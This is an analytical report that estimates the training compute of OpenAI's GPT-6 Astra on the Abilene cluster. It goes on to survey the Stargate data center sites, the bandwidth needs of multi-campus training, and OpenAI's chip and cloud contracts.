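OpenAI's wording, "more than", may also help date the run. Based on Oracle's deliveries, the first two buildings together hold slightly fewer than 100,000 GPUs. If OpenAI's statement is literally true and all the GPUs were in Abilene, the run needed at least part of a third building. Epoch AI estimates that the third building was fully working around May 23. Some of its racks may have started earlier, but Astra probably did not reach its full number of GPUs much before then. May 23 was 103 days before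 the release on September 3.

The run could have started earlier on fewer GPUs. Thompson says, without giving a source, that training began around January 2026, pre-training ended around July, and reinforcement learning paused from August 14 to August 28. If these dates are right, the first months of Astra's pre-training must have shared two buildings with the last months of GPT-5.5's training, and OpenAI could have used more than 100,000 GPUs only for the end of pre-training, reinforcement learning, or both.

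Two other facts help to test Thompson's dates. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, which means that its training data includes text from as late as that month. OpenAI must therefore have been training on new data in April or later, and this fits a pre-training stage that ended in the summer. It also makes it unlikely that Astra is simply GPT-5.5 with more reinforcement learning, since GPT-5.5 was finished by then. (The Stratechery interviewer asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pre-train, and he did not answer directly.)

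The second fact makes an end date in July look a little late. On August 1, OpenAI announced mathematical results obtained with an internal version of Astra, and Altman had shown the model to policymakers in Washington that week. A model that solves research problems has normally been through a good deal of reinforcement learning, so pre-training must have ended before July or early enough in July to leave time for that.

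### An estimate for Astra

The number of GPUs is known approximately, but calculating the size of the run also requires knowing how long it lasted and how much arithmetic each GPU did. OpenAI has disclosed neither, nor has it published the model's parameter count, the precision of the arithmetic, the share of reinforcement learning or whether any other site was used. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was not discussing "internal details and architectures".

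A simple starting point is to assume 90 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

GPT-4's training took about as long, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis's analysis of leaked data, cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The training length also happens to match the timeline in Abilene. There were 103 days between May 23 and the release, or 89 without the two-week pause that Thompson lists.

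With the 8-bit peak, the same calculation gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which requires each GPU to sustain 2,000 teraFLOP per second. Nvidia's tuned 8-bit benchmark with DeepSeek-V3 reached about half that rate, which is close to 40% of the 16-bit peak. So the lower figure, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a good estimate for an efficient 8-bit run. The higher figure assumes that OpenAI trained about twice as fast as Nvidia's benchmark. That is possible, since some model designs are easier to run efficiently than DeepSeek-V3, but the higher figure is better treated as a ceiling.

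The table varies both unknowns for a run on 100,000 GPUs. All of its entries are calculations, not disclosures.

| Average speed per GPU (teraFLOP per second) | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (10% of the 16-bit peak, as in a run that is mostly reinforcement learning) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 405 (the Beam report's average for pre-training, including restarts) | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
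| 1,000 (40% of the 16-bit peak, or 20% of the 8-bit peak) | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2,000 (40% of the 8-bit peak) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

The speed of each GPU changes the total by a factor of eight from the top row to the bottom, while the length of the run changes it by only a factor of four. The timeline also rules out some of the lengths, because a run could not have used more than 100,000 GPUs for 180 days before September if the third building only opened in May.

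An early start would still add to the total. If OpenAI began on January 1 with 50,000 GPUs, moved to 100,000 on May 23 and continued for another 89 days, the run would have used 16 million GPU-days instead of 9 million. At 1,000 teraFLOP per second per GPU, that comes to 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is close to the 180-day entry in the same row, so the last column is a reasonable approximation for Thompson's dates.

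The number of GPUs is the least uncertain of the three terms. Even if "more than 100,000" meant 130,000, the estimate would rise by only 30%.

### Why the average speed is so uncertain

Average speed probably depends most on how the run is split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If each GPU averages 1,000 teraFLOP per second during pre-training and 250 during reinforcement learning, a 90-day run with 60 days of pre-training and 30 of reinforcement learning totals 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reversing the split gives 3.9 × 10²⁶, a third less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no proportions.

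Some of the 100,000 GPUs may not have been training Astra directly. Axios reported that OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. Those supervising models also need GPUs. If OpenAI counted them as part of the run, the number of GPUs is correct, but training Astra itself used less computation than 100,000 GPUs would provide. Safety and alignment work may also have used some of the GPUs. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gave no percentage, and it is unclear whether he meant part of the training run or separate testing.

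Breakdowns also lower the average, and GB200 racks had a poor reputation for reliability in their first year. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, examined this unreliability and the downtime caused by the backplane, which links the GPUs inside a rack. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that a "hard pickup" of Nvidia's hardware had delayed OpenAI's very large models, Brockman replied, "Yes, yes." In April 2026 Nvidia wrote that the 100,000-GPU cluster had set a new standard for reliability at that scale, but it published no figures for downtime. OpenAI did have several months to fix the early problems before it trained Astra.

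A reasonable central estimate for Astra's training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though the true number could easily be three times higher or lower. The central estimate is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The other method of estimating a run's compute, from parameters and tokens, provides a loose check. In the example with 60 days of pre-training, that stage takes 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by six gives 8.6 × 10²⁵, the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model from April 2026, has 49 billion active parameters. A model of that size would have to train on about 1,800 trillion tokens to use that much compute, which is implausible. A model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion would need 86 trillion.

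So if Astra's pre-training was anywhere near this large, the model must have far more active parameters than DeepSeek's. Kan and colleagues believe that this was already true of the leading closed models in April. Astra's price also suggests a larger model, although price is as weak a guide to size as it was for GPT-5.5. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, up from $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. If Astra is not that large, more of the GPUs' time must have gone to reinforcement learning, and the total is probably nearer the low end of the range.

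### Comparison with outside estimates

Independent estimates of either run's total are hard to find. Thompson has figures for Astra's parameters, data and training time but shares them only with paying clients. The most useful comparisons come from analysts' forecasts and estimates from before Astra existed.

In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. The standard chip at the time was the H100, and Astra's hardware was equivalent to about 255,000 H100s, which is above his minimum. Astra's training run could therefore have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but may not have. At 1,000 teraFLOP per second each, 100,000 GPUs would need 116 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, somewhat longer than the time between the third building's opening and Astra's release.

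Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* predicted that the next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that OpenAI had temporarily found it quicker to improve its models through post-training than through a larger pre-training run, and would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training. OpenAI describes Astra as its largest run ever, which fits the forecast if "largest" refers to total compute. If it refers only to the number of GPUs running at once, a shorter run could be the largest without using the most compute.

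That reading is possible but unlikely. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, before Abilene had any of the faster GB200s. Astra's training run would have to have been very short or very inefficient to end up smaller than GPT-4.5's. In Epoch AI's dataset, the first model with an estimated training run above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, also from February 2025. Every entry in the table is above that level except 45 days of very slow training, which falls just short.

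## The dropped expansion and the Stargate sites that come next

Astra's training run used about a quarter of the GPUs that the finished Abilene campus can hold, so OpenAI could do a run several times as large there without new buildings. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of facility power. OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the site next door. OpenAI's next large clusters will therefore be elsewhere, the closest 20 km away.

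### How the expansion fell through

Bloomberg reported on March 6, 2026, that Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned the expansion. On March 9, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", according to 3DTested's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle said that two buildings were fully operational and that it had completed leasing for the 4.5 GW of capacity in its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI. Neither statement contradicted Bloomberg's report, which concerned a separate lease for additional buildings. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then clarified that the companies "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" but that the 4.5 GW agreement was on track.

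Sachin Katti, the OpenAI executive in charge of expanding its computing, confirmed that OpenAI had "considered expanding" Abilene further but had chosen to put the capacity in other locations. On March 10, Oracle said that Abilene "remains on schedule", referring to the original eight buildings, which later missed their mid-2026 target.

Katti did not explain why other locations were better. Press reports gave several reasons. Financing negotiations had failed, and Oracle reportedly had negative free cash flow and more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments. The reports also mentioned a winter storm that disrupted the liquid cooling and took buildings offline for several days. Altman referred to a weather outage in his March speech, so an outage did happen. But the weather is a weak reason to leave, because OpenAI is adding capacity in neighboring Shackelford County, which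 has the same weather.

The Information, a technology news site, called the power supply the "real reason". Electricity for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling Rubin, the generation of GPUs after Blackwell. On this account, OpenAI did not want to pay for Blackwell chips that would be out of date before the site had power to run them.

Epoch AI's figures imply about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at the expansion site with Rubin chips, compared with 1,240 for the earlier generation at the existing Abilene campus. But Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Rubin chips in the buildings that OpenAI gave up, and Oracle could have done the same. On current estimates, OpenAI also gained little time by going elsewhere, since its first building in Shackelford County should open only a month before Microsoft's first building in Abilene, though in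 March it may have expected better dates. Financing is the explanation that best fits what happened next, because a richer company took the same site despite the wait for power, but the evidence for it is still secondhand.

Crusoe had to find a new tenant. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and then approached Meta about a lease, to keep its competitor AMD's chips out of the site. Neither Meta nor Crusoe confirmed a deal. By mid-April, Microsoft was the tenant. It had reportedly planned to rent the original campus too, before Stargate existed.

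Reports describe the expansion as either 600 MW or 900 MW. The smaller figure may be IT power and the larger one facility power. Epoch AI projects 672 MW of IT power for Microsoft's site, which would mean about 940 MW of facility power at Abilene's ratio of 1.4 between the two. Epoch AI expects the first of the site's two buildings to start operating in September 2027 and the second in November. It takes those dates from state filings and adds no time for delays. At the original campus, such dates were about two months too early for the third and fourth buildings, so Microsoft's second building could start in early 2028 instead.

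With both buildings, Microsoft would have 1.48 million H100-equivalents, 45% more than OpenAI's entire campus, while using less power. If OpenAI had kept the expansion and equipped it the same way, it would have had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents on adjoining land by the end of 2027.

### Five sites in four states

OpenAI had already chosen other locations before it dropped the expansion. In September 2025 it announced sites in Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico and Lordstown in Ohio, and an unnamed site in the Midwest, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan, have since joined the list. In April 2026, Epoch AI put the total planned capacity, including Abilene, at more than 9 GW.

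Lordstown is unlikely to host a large training run. It is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and Epoch AI expects at most 0.3 GW of data center capacity there. The table covers the other five sites and a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI leased in August 2026.

| Site | Builder | Planned capacity | Power source | Chips | First realistic date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
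| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 GW IT | On-site gas | Nvidia Rubin generation (estimate) | August 2027 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW facility | Mostly new generation and storage | Not disclosed | Spring 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Stack and BorderPlex | 1.75 GW IT | On-site fuel cells running on gas | Not disclosed | 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 GW facility | Grid | Not disclosed | Early 2028 |
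| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 GW facility | Grid, with batteries | Not disclosed | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | About 8 GW IT | Grid, with new gas plants | Nvidia | 2028 |

**Shackelford County** has the best-documented timetable. The developer Vantage is building Frontier, a campus of ten 140 MW buildings, just across the county line from Abilene. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The campus will generate its own electricity from gas, and Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* names the engine maker INNIO and the power company VoltaGrid as partners. In mid-April 2026, the first building had a steel frame and part of its roof.

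Vantage has promised to hand over that building in late 2026, but a Texas filing gives February 2027 as its completion date. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) adds six months to install and test the equipment, which gives August 2027. Two more buildings would follow by mid-November 2027 and the last one in November 2028.

If Rubin chips fill the first building, it will hold about 308,000 H100-equivalents, more than the two Abilene buildings that a run of Astra's size would fill. Abilene should remain the largest of the Texas sites until February 2028, when the campus would overtake it with the opening of a fourth building.

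**Milam County** could open earlier. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, calls it a "fast-build" site and plans to supply most of its electricity from new generation and storage. SoftBank will own the hardware. Satellite images from March 2026 showed framing and roofing on the first building, and state filings indicated delivery by October. Adding the same six months as at Shackelford gives an opening date of April 2027, which depends on SB Energy finishing the building on schedule and having power ready. The size of the first building is not public.

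The **Port Washington** and **Saline Township** campuses were at the foundation stage in early 2026. Lighthouse, Vantage's campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, will draw on the grid, with 70% of its power from solar, wind and battery storage. Converge Digest gives its target date as 2028. In Saline Township, Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power for Related Digital's campus, and the project will pay for a battery system. Epoch AI expects both campuses to be complete in late 2028 but gives no dates for their first buildings.

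Abilene's first building took 16 months from the start of land clearing to full operation, and Shackelford's should take about 24. Work began in Saline Township, Michigan, in late 2025 and in Port Washington in early 2026. At Shackelford's pace, Saline Township's first building would be fully operational in roughly late 2027 and Port Washington's in early 2028, though local opposition could delay the Saline Township campus.

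Oracle will own the chips at both campuses. Epoch AI expects the later Stargate sites to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at first and Rubin chips afterward. By 2028 the choice will probably be Rubin or its successor.

### The gas supply in New Mexico

The Doña Ana County campus, also called Project Jupiter, would be the largest of the five, but it has no fuel supply yet. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, and Oracle will rent it for 18 years, according to Cleanview. The campus would stay off the grid and run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn natural gas into electricity without burning it. The gas would arrive by Green Chile, a pipeline that Energy Transfer wants to build through its subsidiary Transwestern.

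In August 2026, Transwestern moved the pipeline's start date from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, attributes the delay to New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, who refused in March and again in July to let the route cross state trust land. She objected to the project's emissions and water use, and D’Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, reported that she also expected it to earn little revenue for the state's land.

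The pipeline also faced a federal obstacle. Transwestern had applied in January under a fast procedure that lets a company build if nobody objects in time. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected on April 13 because the application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not affect historic properties. Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline for supplying it, so the pipeline needs a full review of its own, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). The pipeline would therefore have missed its August date even if the commissioner had said yes.

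In July, SemiAnalysis expected a delay of one to two years, assuming a full federal review takes 18 to 24 months, according to *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) from the Russian trade site ServerNews. Four days after the ServerNews article, FERC published a much faster schedule. It planned to issue its environmental assessment on September 4 and gave other agencies until December 3 to decide on their permits. In October, Bowling (2026) reported in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* that the state's attorney general had called the federal review "inadequate".

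The February date looks optimistic even if FERC keeps to its schedule. December 3 is 60 days before February 1, and in that time Transwestern would need FERC's approval, a legal route and 17.8 miles of finished pipe. Oracle told FERC in May that "time is of the essence", but in August it said the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

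Oracle has considered trucking in gas, as it has done for over a year at a data center in Salt Lake City, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Trucked gas could power only a small part of the campus. SemiAnalysis estimated that 100 MW would take about 55 tankers a day and that 200 MW was the practical limit. At that rate, the full 2.45 GW would take about 1,350 tankers a day.

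The pipeline would carry up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, equivalent to about 4.9 GW of heat. If the fuel cells turned half of that into electricity, they would produce about 2.4 GW, so the finished campus would need nearly all of the pipeline's capacity.

More gas would not help yet, because the fuel cells need an air quality permit. Work on the power plant had not started by mid-October, according to *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026). The state's deadline for a decision was November 23. In July, Oracle had complained that opponents were "deliberately foot-dragging" over the public hearing, according to News From The States. But in early November the developers joined the state in asking to postpone it, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026), which also reports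 that the buildings they had already put up had no power.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) estimates that the whole campus will be complete at the end of 2028. The estimate, made in July, adds a year to the completion date in a stormwater permit. Some buildings could open sooner, but the permit, the power plant and the pipeline are all outstanding, so 2028 seems the earliest realistic year for a large cluster.

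### The Ohio campus is 8 GW of computing

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI (2026) gives the campus's capacity as "approximately 8 gigawatts-IT". Some headlines called it a 10-gigawatt data center, but *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) explains in its text that the 10 GW figure refers to the new energy infrastructure that will support the site.

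Even 8 GW is nearly ten times Abilene's IT power, but most of it is years away. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus under a 20-year lease, and construction will run through 2032. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, mostly over existing power lines. The rest requires new power plants and transmission lines, and the whole development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

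Nvidia has promised credit support for the land, power and buildings needed for the first 4.25 GW. It has an option to cover the remaining 3.75 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. The later half of the campus is therefore less certain than the first.

OpenAI says this capacity is for both "frontier training" and its products. The 800 MW due in 2028 would roughly match the whole Abilene campus and would power newer chips, so the Ohio site could host a very large training run within about a year of Shackelford's first building.

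### Why pre-training needs chips close together

A single training run can use GPUs across seven or eight campuses only if they exchange data fast enough. How fast that is depends on what they exchange.

In pre-training, developers usually divide a large cluster's GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. In each round, called a step, every group processes its share of a batch of text and calculates gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter. The groups then average their gradients and update the model, so they start the next step with identical copies.

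The GPUs inside a group depend on each other much more closely. They hold different parts of one copy of the model, so they have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. Within a rack, these exchanges take microseconds. Over 20 km of optical fiber, travel time alone is about 100 microseconds each way, and the volume of data would be enormous, so any sensible design would keep each group on one campus.

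Averaging gradients is far easier at a distance because it happens only once per step. Suppose OpenAI connected all of Abilene to the first three Shackelford buildings in late 2027. At 1,000 teraFLOP per second each, Abilene's 400,000 GPUs would sustain 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The three Shackelford buildings would have about 91% as many H100-equivalents as Abilene, bringing the total to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

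Now take a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, of which 1 trillion are active for each token, and a batch of 400 million tokens. With six operations per active parameter per token, one step takes

6 × 10¹² × 4 × 10⁸ ÷ (7.6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 3.2 seconds.

Each campus can add up its own gradients first, so only one combined set has to cross in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that set is 160 terabits per step, or about 50 terabits per second. A pair of modern optical fibers carries roughly 30 to 70 terabits per second, so one or two pairs would be enough. If the exchange could only use half of each step, the link would need two to four pairs, and overland cables can hold hundreds.

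The GPU links inside a single GB200 rack carry about 1,040 terabits per second, some twenty times as much as this connection between two campuses. Halving the batch size would halve the length of a training step and double the bandwidth needed. Larger batches need less bandwidth, but very large ones eventually waste computation because each extra token improves the update less.

Delay is a minor problem for this kind of exchange. Doña Ana County is about 650 km from Abilene in a straight line, so a signal would take a little over 3 milliseconds of a three-second step. Securing enough fiber along the whole route would be harder. Each site could also train alone for many steps and combine its results with the others only occasionally. That would reduce the traffic, but the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the model might learn less from the same computation.

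### Reinforcement learning at a distance

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because each copy of the model can write its answers without waiting for the others. A remote site needs the updated model from time to time and sends back text and scores.

A copy of the same 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter is 80 terabits. Sending a new copy every ten minutes takes about 0.13 terabits per second, less than 1% of what pre-training would need. The text sent back is tiny by comparison, since a 128,000-token attempt fits in about a megabyte.

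The drawback is that the remote GPUs work with a slightly outdated model, so some of their attempts are less useful for training. Systems with very long attempts have this problem even within one building, because the model may change before an attempt is finished. OpenAI could therefore update a model in Abilene and generate attempts in Milam County, Michigan or Ohio. Such a run could use far more GPUs than any one campus holds, although the central site would still have to process all the attempts.

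### Could OpenAI join Abilene and Shackelford?

Abilene and Shackelford are the best candidates for a joint pre-training run. They are 20 km apart, Oracle owns or will own the chips at both, and OpenAI is the user of both. Oracle also advertises Abilene's network, Zettascale10, for linking several data centers. By late November 2027, Abilene and the first three Shackelford buildings would together have about 1.94 million H100-equivalents, 7.6 times as many as a run on 100,000 GB200 GPUs uses.

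To train one model across both campuses, engineers would have to give each Rubin GPU at Shackelford more of every batch than each Blackwell GPU at Abilene, or the faster Rubin chips would sit idle part of the time. A power, cooling or fiber failure at either campus could interrupt the entire run. OpenAI would also have to take both campuses off other work for weeks or months.

None of this rules out a joint run, but neither OpenAI nor Oracle has announced one, or a fiber link to support it. OpenAI may have given up the site next door because it considers 20 km close enough for its largest runs, or because it has no plans for a run that needs more than one campus. The Ohio lease shows that it still wants a lot of computing in one place, but that campus will not have its first 800 MW until 2028. Before then, OpenAI's simplest way to do a larger run is to use more of Abilene.

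## OpenAI's other computing contracts

Abilene and the other Stargate campuses provide only part of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also rents GPUs from several cloud companies and has agreements with four chip makers. By November 2025 it had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to about 30 GW of capacity, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025). At the time, it was reportedly earning about $13 billion a year, and less than 2 GW was running. Some of the agreements included in the total were much more binding on OpenAI than others.

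### Four kinds of promise

Press reports often add together four kinds of agreement. The simplest is a rental of capacity that OpenAI already uses and pays for. A binding purchase is a signed contract for computing that the supplier will deliver later, sometimes over many years. An option or milestone deal sets a maximum purchase, and the amount OpenAI buys depends on later choices or on targets such as a first delivery. A letter of intent describes a plan and normally obliges neither side to spend anything.

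| Partner | Announced | Size | Hardware | Delivery | Kind of promise and status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025, besides Abilene | 4.5 GW, about $300 billion over five years | Nvidia GPUs | 2025–2028, with Abilene | Purchase; Abilene in use, other sites under construction |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion | Azure cloud, chips not specified | Not disclosed | Purchase; Azure already in use |
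| SoftBank | September 2025 and August 2026 | 1.2 GW in Texas, about 8 GW IT in Ohio | Nvidia in Ohio | 2027–2032 | Long-term site deals; the Ohio lease depends on permits and financing |
| CoreWeave | March, May and September 2025 | $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs | From 2025 | Purchase, partly cancelable; in use |
| Amazon | November 2025 and February 2026 | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Nvidia GPUs, then about 2 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips | Seven and eight years | Purchase; first part in use |
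| Google | 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cloud contract with no public terms |
| Nvidia | September 2025, revised in 2026 | 10 GW, now about 12 GW and possibly 16 GW | Nvidia GPUs | Through 2030 | Began as a letter of intent; now a mix of existing and planned commitments |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | AMD Instinct GPUs | From late 2026 | Milestone deal; one provider named, for 457 MW |
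| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW | Chips that OpenAI designs itself | Late 2026 to 2029 | Term sheet for the racks; no purchase total disclosed |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW, about $20 billion | Cerebras's very large single-wafer chips | Through 2028 | Purchase, partly cancelable |

### The signed purchases

OpenAI's signed contracts total $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which draws on the site's own tracker. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion, Microsoft for $250 billion, and CoreWeave and Cerebras together for $42.4 billion. The remaining $138 billion equals the sum of the two Amazon contracts, so the total seems to exclude Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, even though the last three account for the largest gigawatt figures in the headlines.

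Even these signed contracts may not bind OpenAI to the full amount. OpenAI publishes no financial filings, and its suppliers' documents do not show whether it can cancel $688 billion of the total (94%). It can cancel part of the rest. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had to describe the terms of its contracts when it filed to go public, so AIStockWire can list $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable.

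The Oracle contract is the largest. OpenAI's announcement, *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), put the two companies' combined capacity under development, including Abilene, at more than 5 GW and 2 million chips. Scott (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, describes the contract as worth $300 billion over five years. Spread evenly, that would be $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026.

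In October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, it contracted to buy $250 billion of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three months later, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog (signed orders it has yet to fulfill). Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI's share as "nearly $250 billion", but 45% of $625 billion is about $281 billion. The additional $31 billion may come from older orders.

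Amazon became a supplier in November 2025 with a $38 billion contract for Nvidia GPUs. In February 2026 the companies added $100 billion and about 2 GW of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google is also a supplier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) dates Google's contract to 2025, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published a price or a capacity.

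CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs), signed three contracts with OpenAI in 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total. Subtracting that amount from AIStockWire's combined figure leaves $20 billion for Cerebras, about twice the value the companies gave in January 2026. The increase reflects a larger agreement that Cerebras disclosed in the spring.

SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy provides sites rather than a cloud service. In Ohio, OpenAI will be a direct tenant at a data center campus for the first time, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. The Ohio lease covers a building with power but not the chips inside it, whereas in Abilene Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays to use them. OpenAI and Nvidia were reportedly discussing how to finance up to $350 billion of chips for the Ohio site.

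### The agreements with chip makers

Nvidia's agreement has changed the most. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026.

By February 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was telling reporters that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round that month instead. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 GW through 2030. That total is larger than the original 10 GW and probably firmer, but it still combines signed orders with plans.

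Under its agreement with AMD, OpenAI plans to deploy 6 GW of AMD chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it buys chips and as AMD's share price rises, so the warrant works like a discount that grows with the size of the order.

TensorWave, which runs only AMD hardware, is the first cloud company to supply part of those 6 GW under its own name. According to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), it will provide 457 MW for six years, with the first capacity due in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. TensorWave had only 35 MW installed when it signed, according to *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), so it would have to grow to about 13 times its size in little more than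 a year.

Broadcom is helping turn OpenAI's chip design into a product. In October 2025 the companies announced 10 GW of these chips, to be delivered from late 2026 to the end of 2029. For the racks, they had signed only a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a contract before the parties write it.

### How one gigawatt becomes two

A data center needs a site, power and chips. OpenAI often announces these separately, so adding up the announcements counts the same capacity more than once.

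Each gigawatt at the Ohio campus is part of the roughly 8 GW that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy. The campus will use only Nvidia chips, so the same gigawatt is also part of Nvidia's 12 GW. Adding the lease to the chip agreement therefore counts each of those gigawatts twice.

Nvidia's figures confirm the overlap. Its total would rise from about 12 GW to about 16 GW if it extended its support from the first 4.25 GW in Ohio to the remaining 3.75 GW, so the 12 GW already include the first 4.25 GW. Adding the whole 8 GW lease to the 16 GW would count the lease twice and give 24 GW.

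The Oracle agreement overlaps with Nvidia's in the same way, because Oracle fills Stargate buildings with Nvidia racks. The dollar figures also overlap, because Oracle pays Nvidia for each GPU and recovers the price through OpenAI's rent. The GPU therefore counts toward both Oracle's $300 billion and the roughly $600 billion of sales that Nvidia expects from OpenAI through 2030. AIStockWire similarly leaves $201 billion of data center leases out of its total because a tenant may resell the leased space as cloud computing.

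The capacity that TensorWave will provide could also be double-counted, though on a smaller scale. Dina reports that the contract falls under the AMD partnership. If so, its 457 MW are already included in the partnership's 6 GW and make up 7.6% of it. Nexithon Technologies notes that the companies have not explicitly said that the contract is part of the partnership.

### Which contracts suit a large training run

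A large pre-training run requires many GPUs of the same kind on a fast network, preferably on one campus. Oracle's contract already provides this. In a November 2026 statement, Oracle described Abilene as the campus "where Astra-6 was trained", which confirms that the Texas site OpenAI mentioned in September was Abilene. Oracle also said the campus was "nearly complete", so the last two buildings may not have been fully working by then. It said it expected to hand over the first Rubin racks in Shackelford County within weeks.

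The Ohio lease is the other contract with an explicit training purpose, although OpenAI did not say how much of it was for training and how much for serving its products. In its February 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI did divide a block of future Nvidia capacity, with 2 GW of Rubin systems for training and 3 GW for inference. Two gigawatts is well above Abilene's capacity, but OpenAI did not say that it would all be in one place.

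CoreWeave said the September 2025 expansion of its contract would support the training of OpenAI's next models, and Amazon said its 2025 contract was for both training and answering ChatGPT users. Microsoft has sites large enough for a flagship training run, such as its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, but OpenAI's promise to spend $250 billion on Azure does not reserve any particular cluster.

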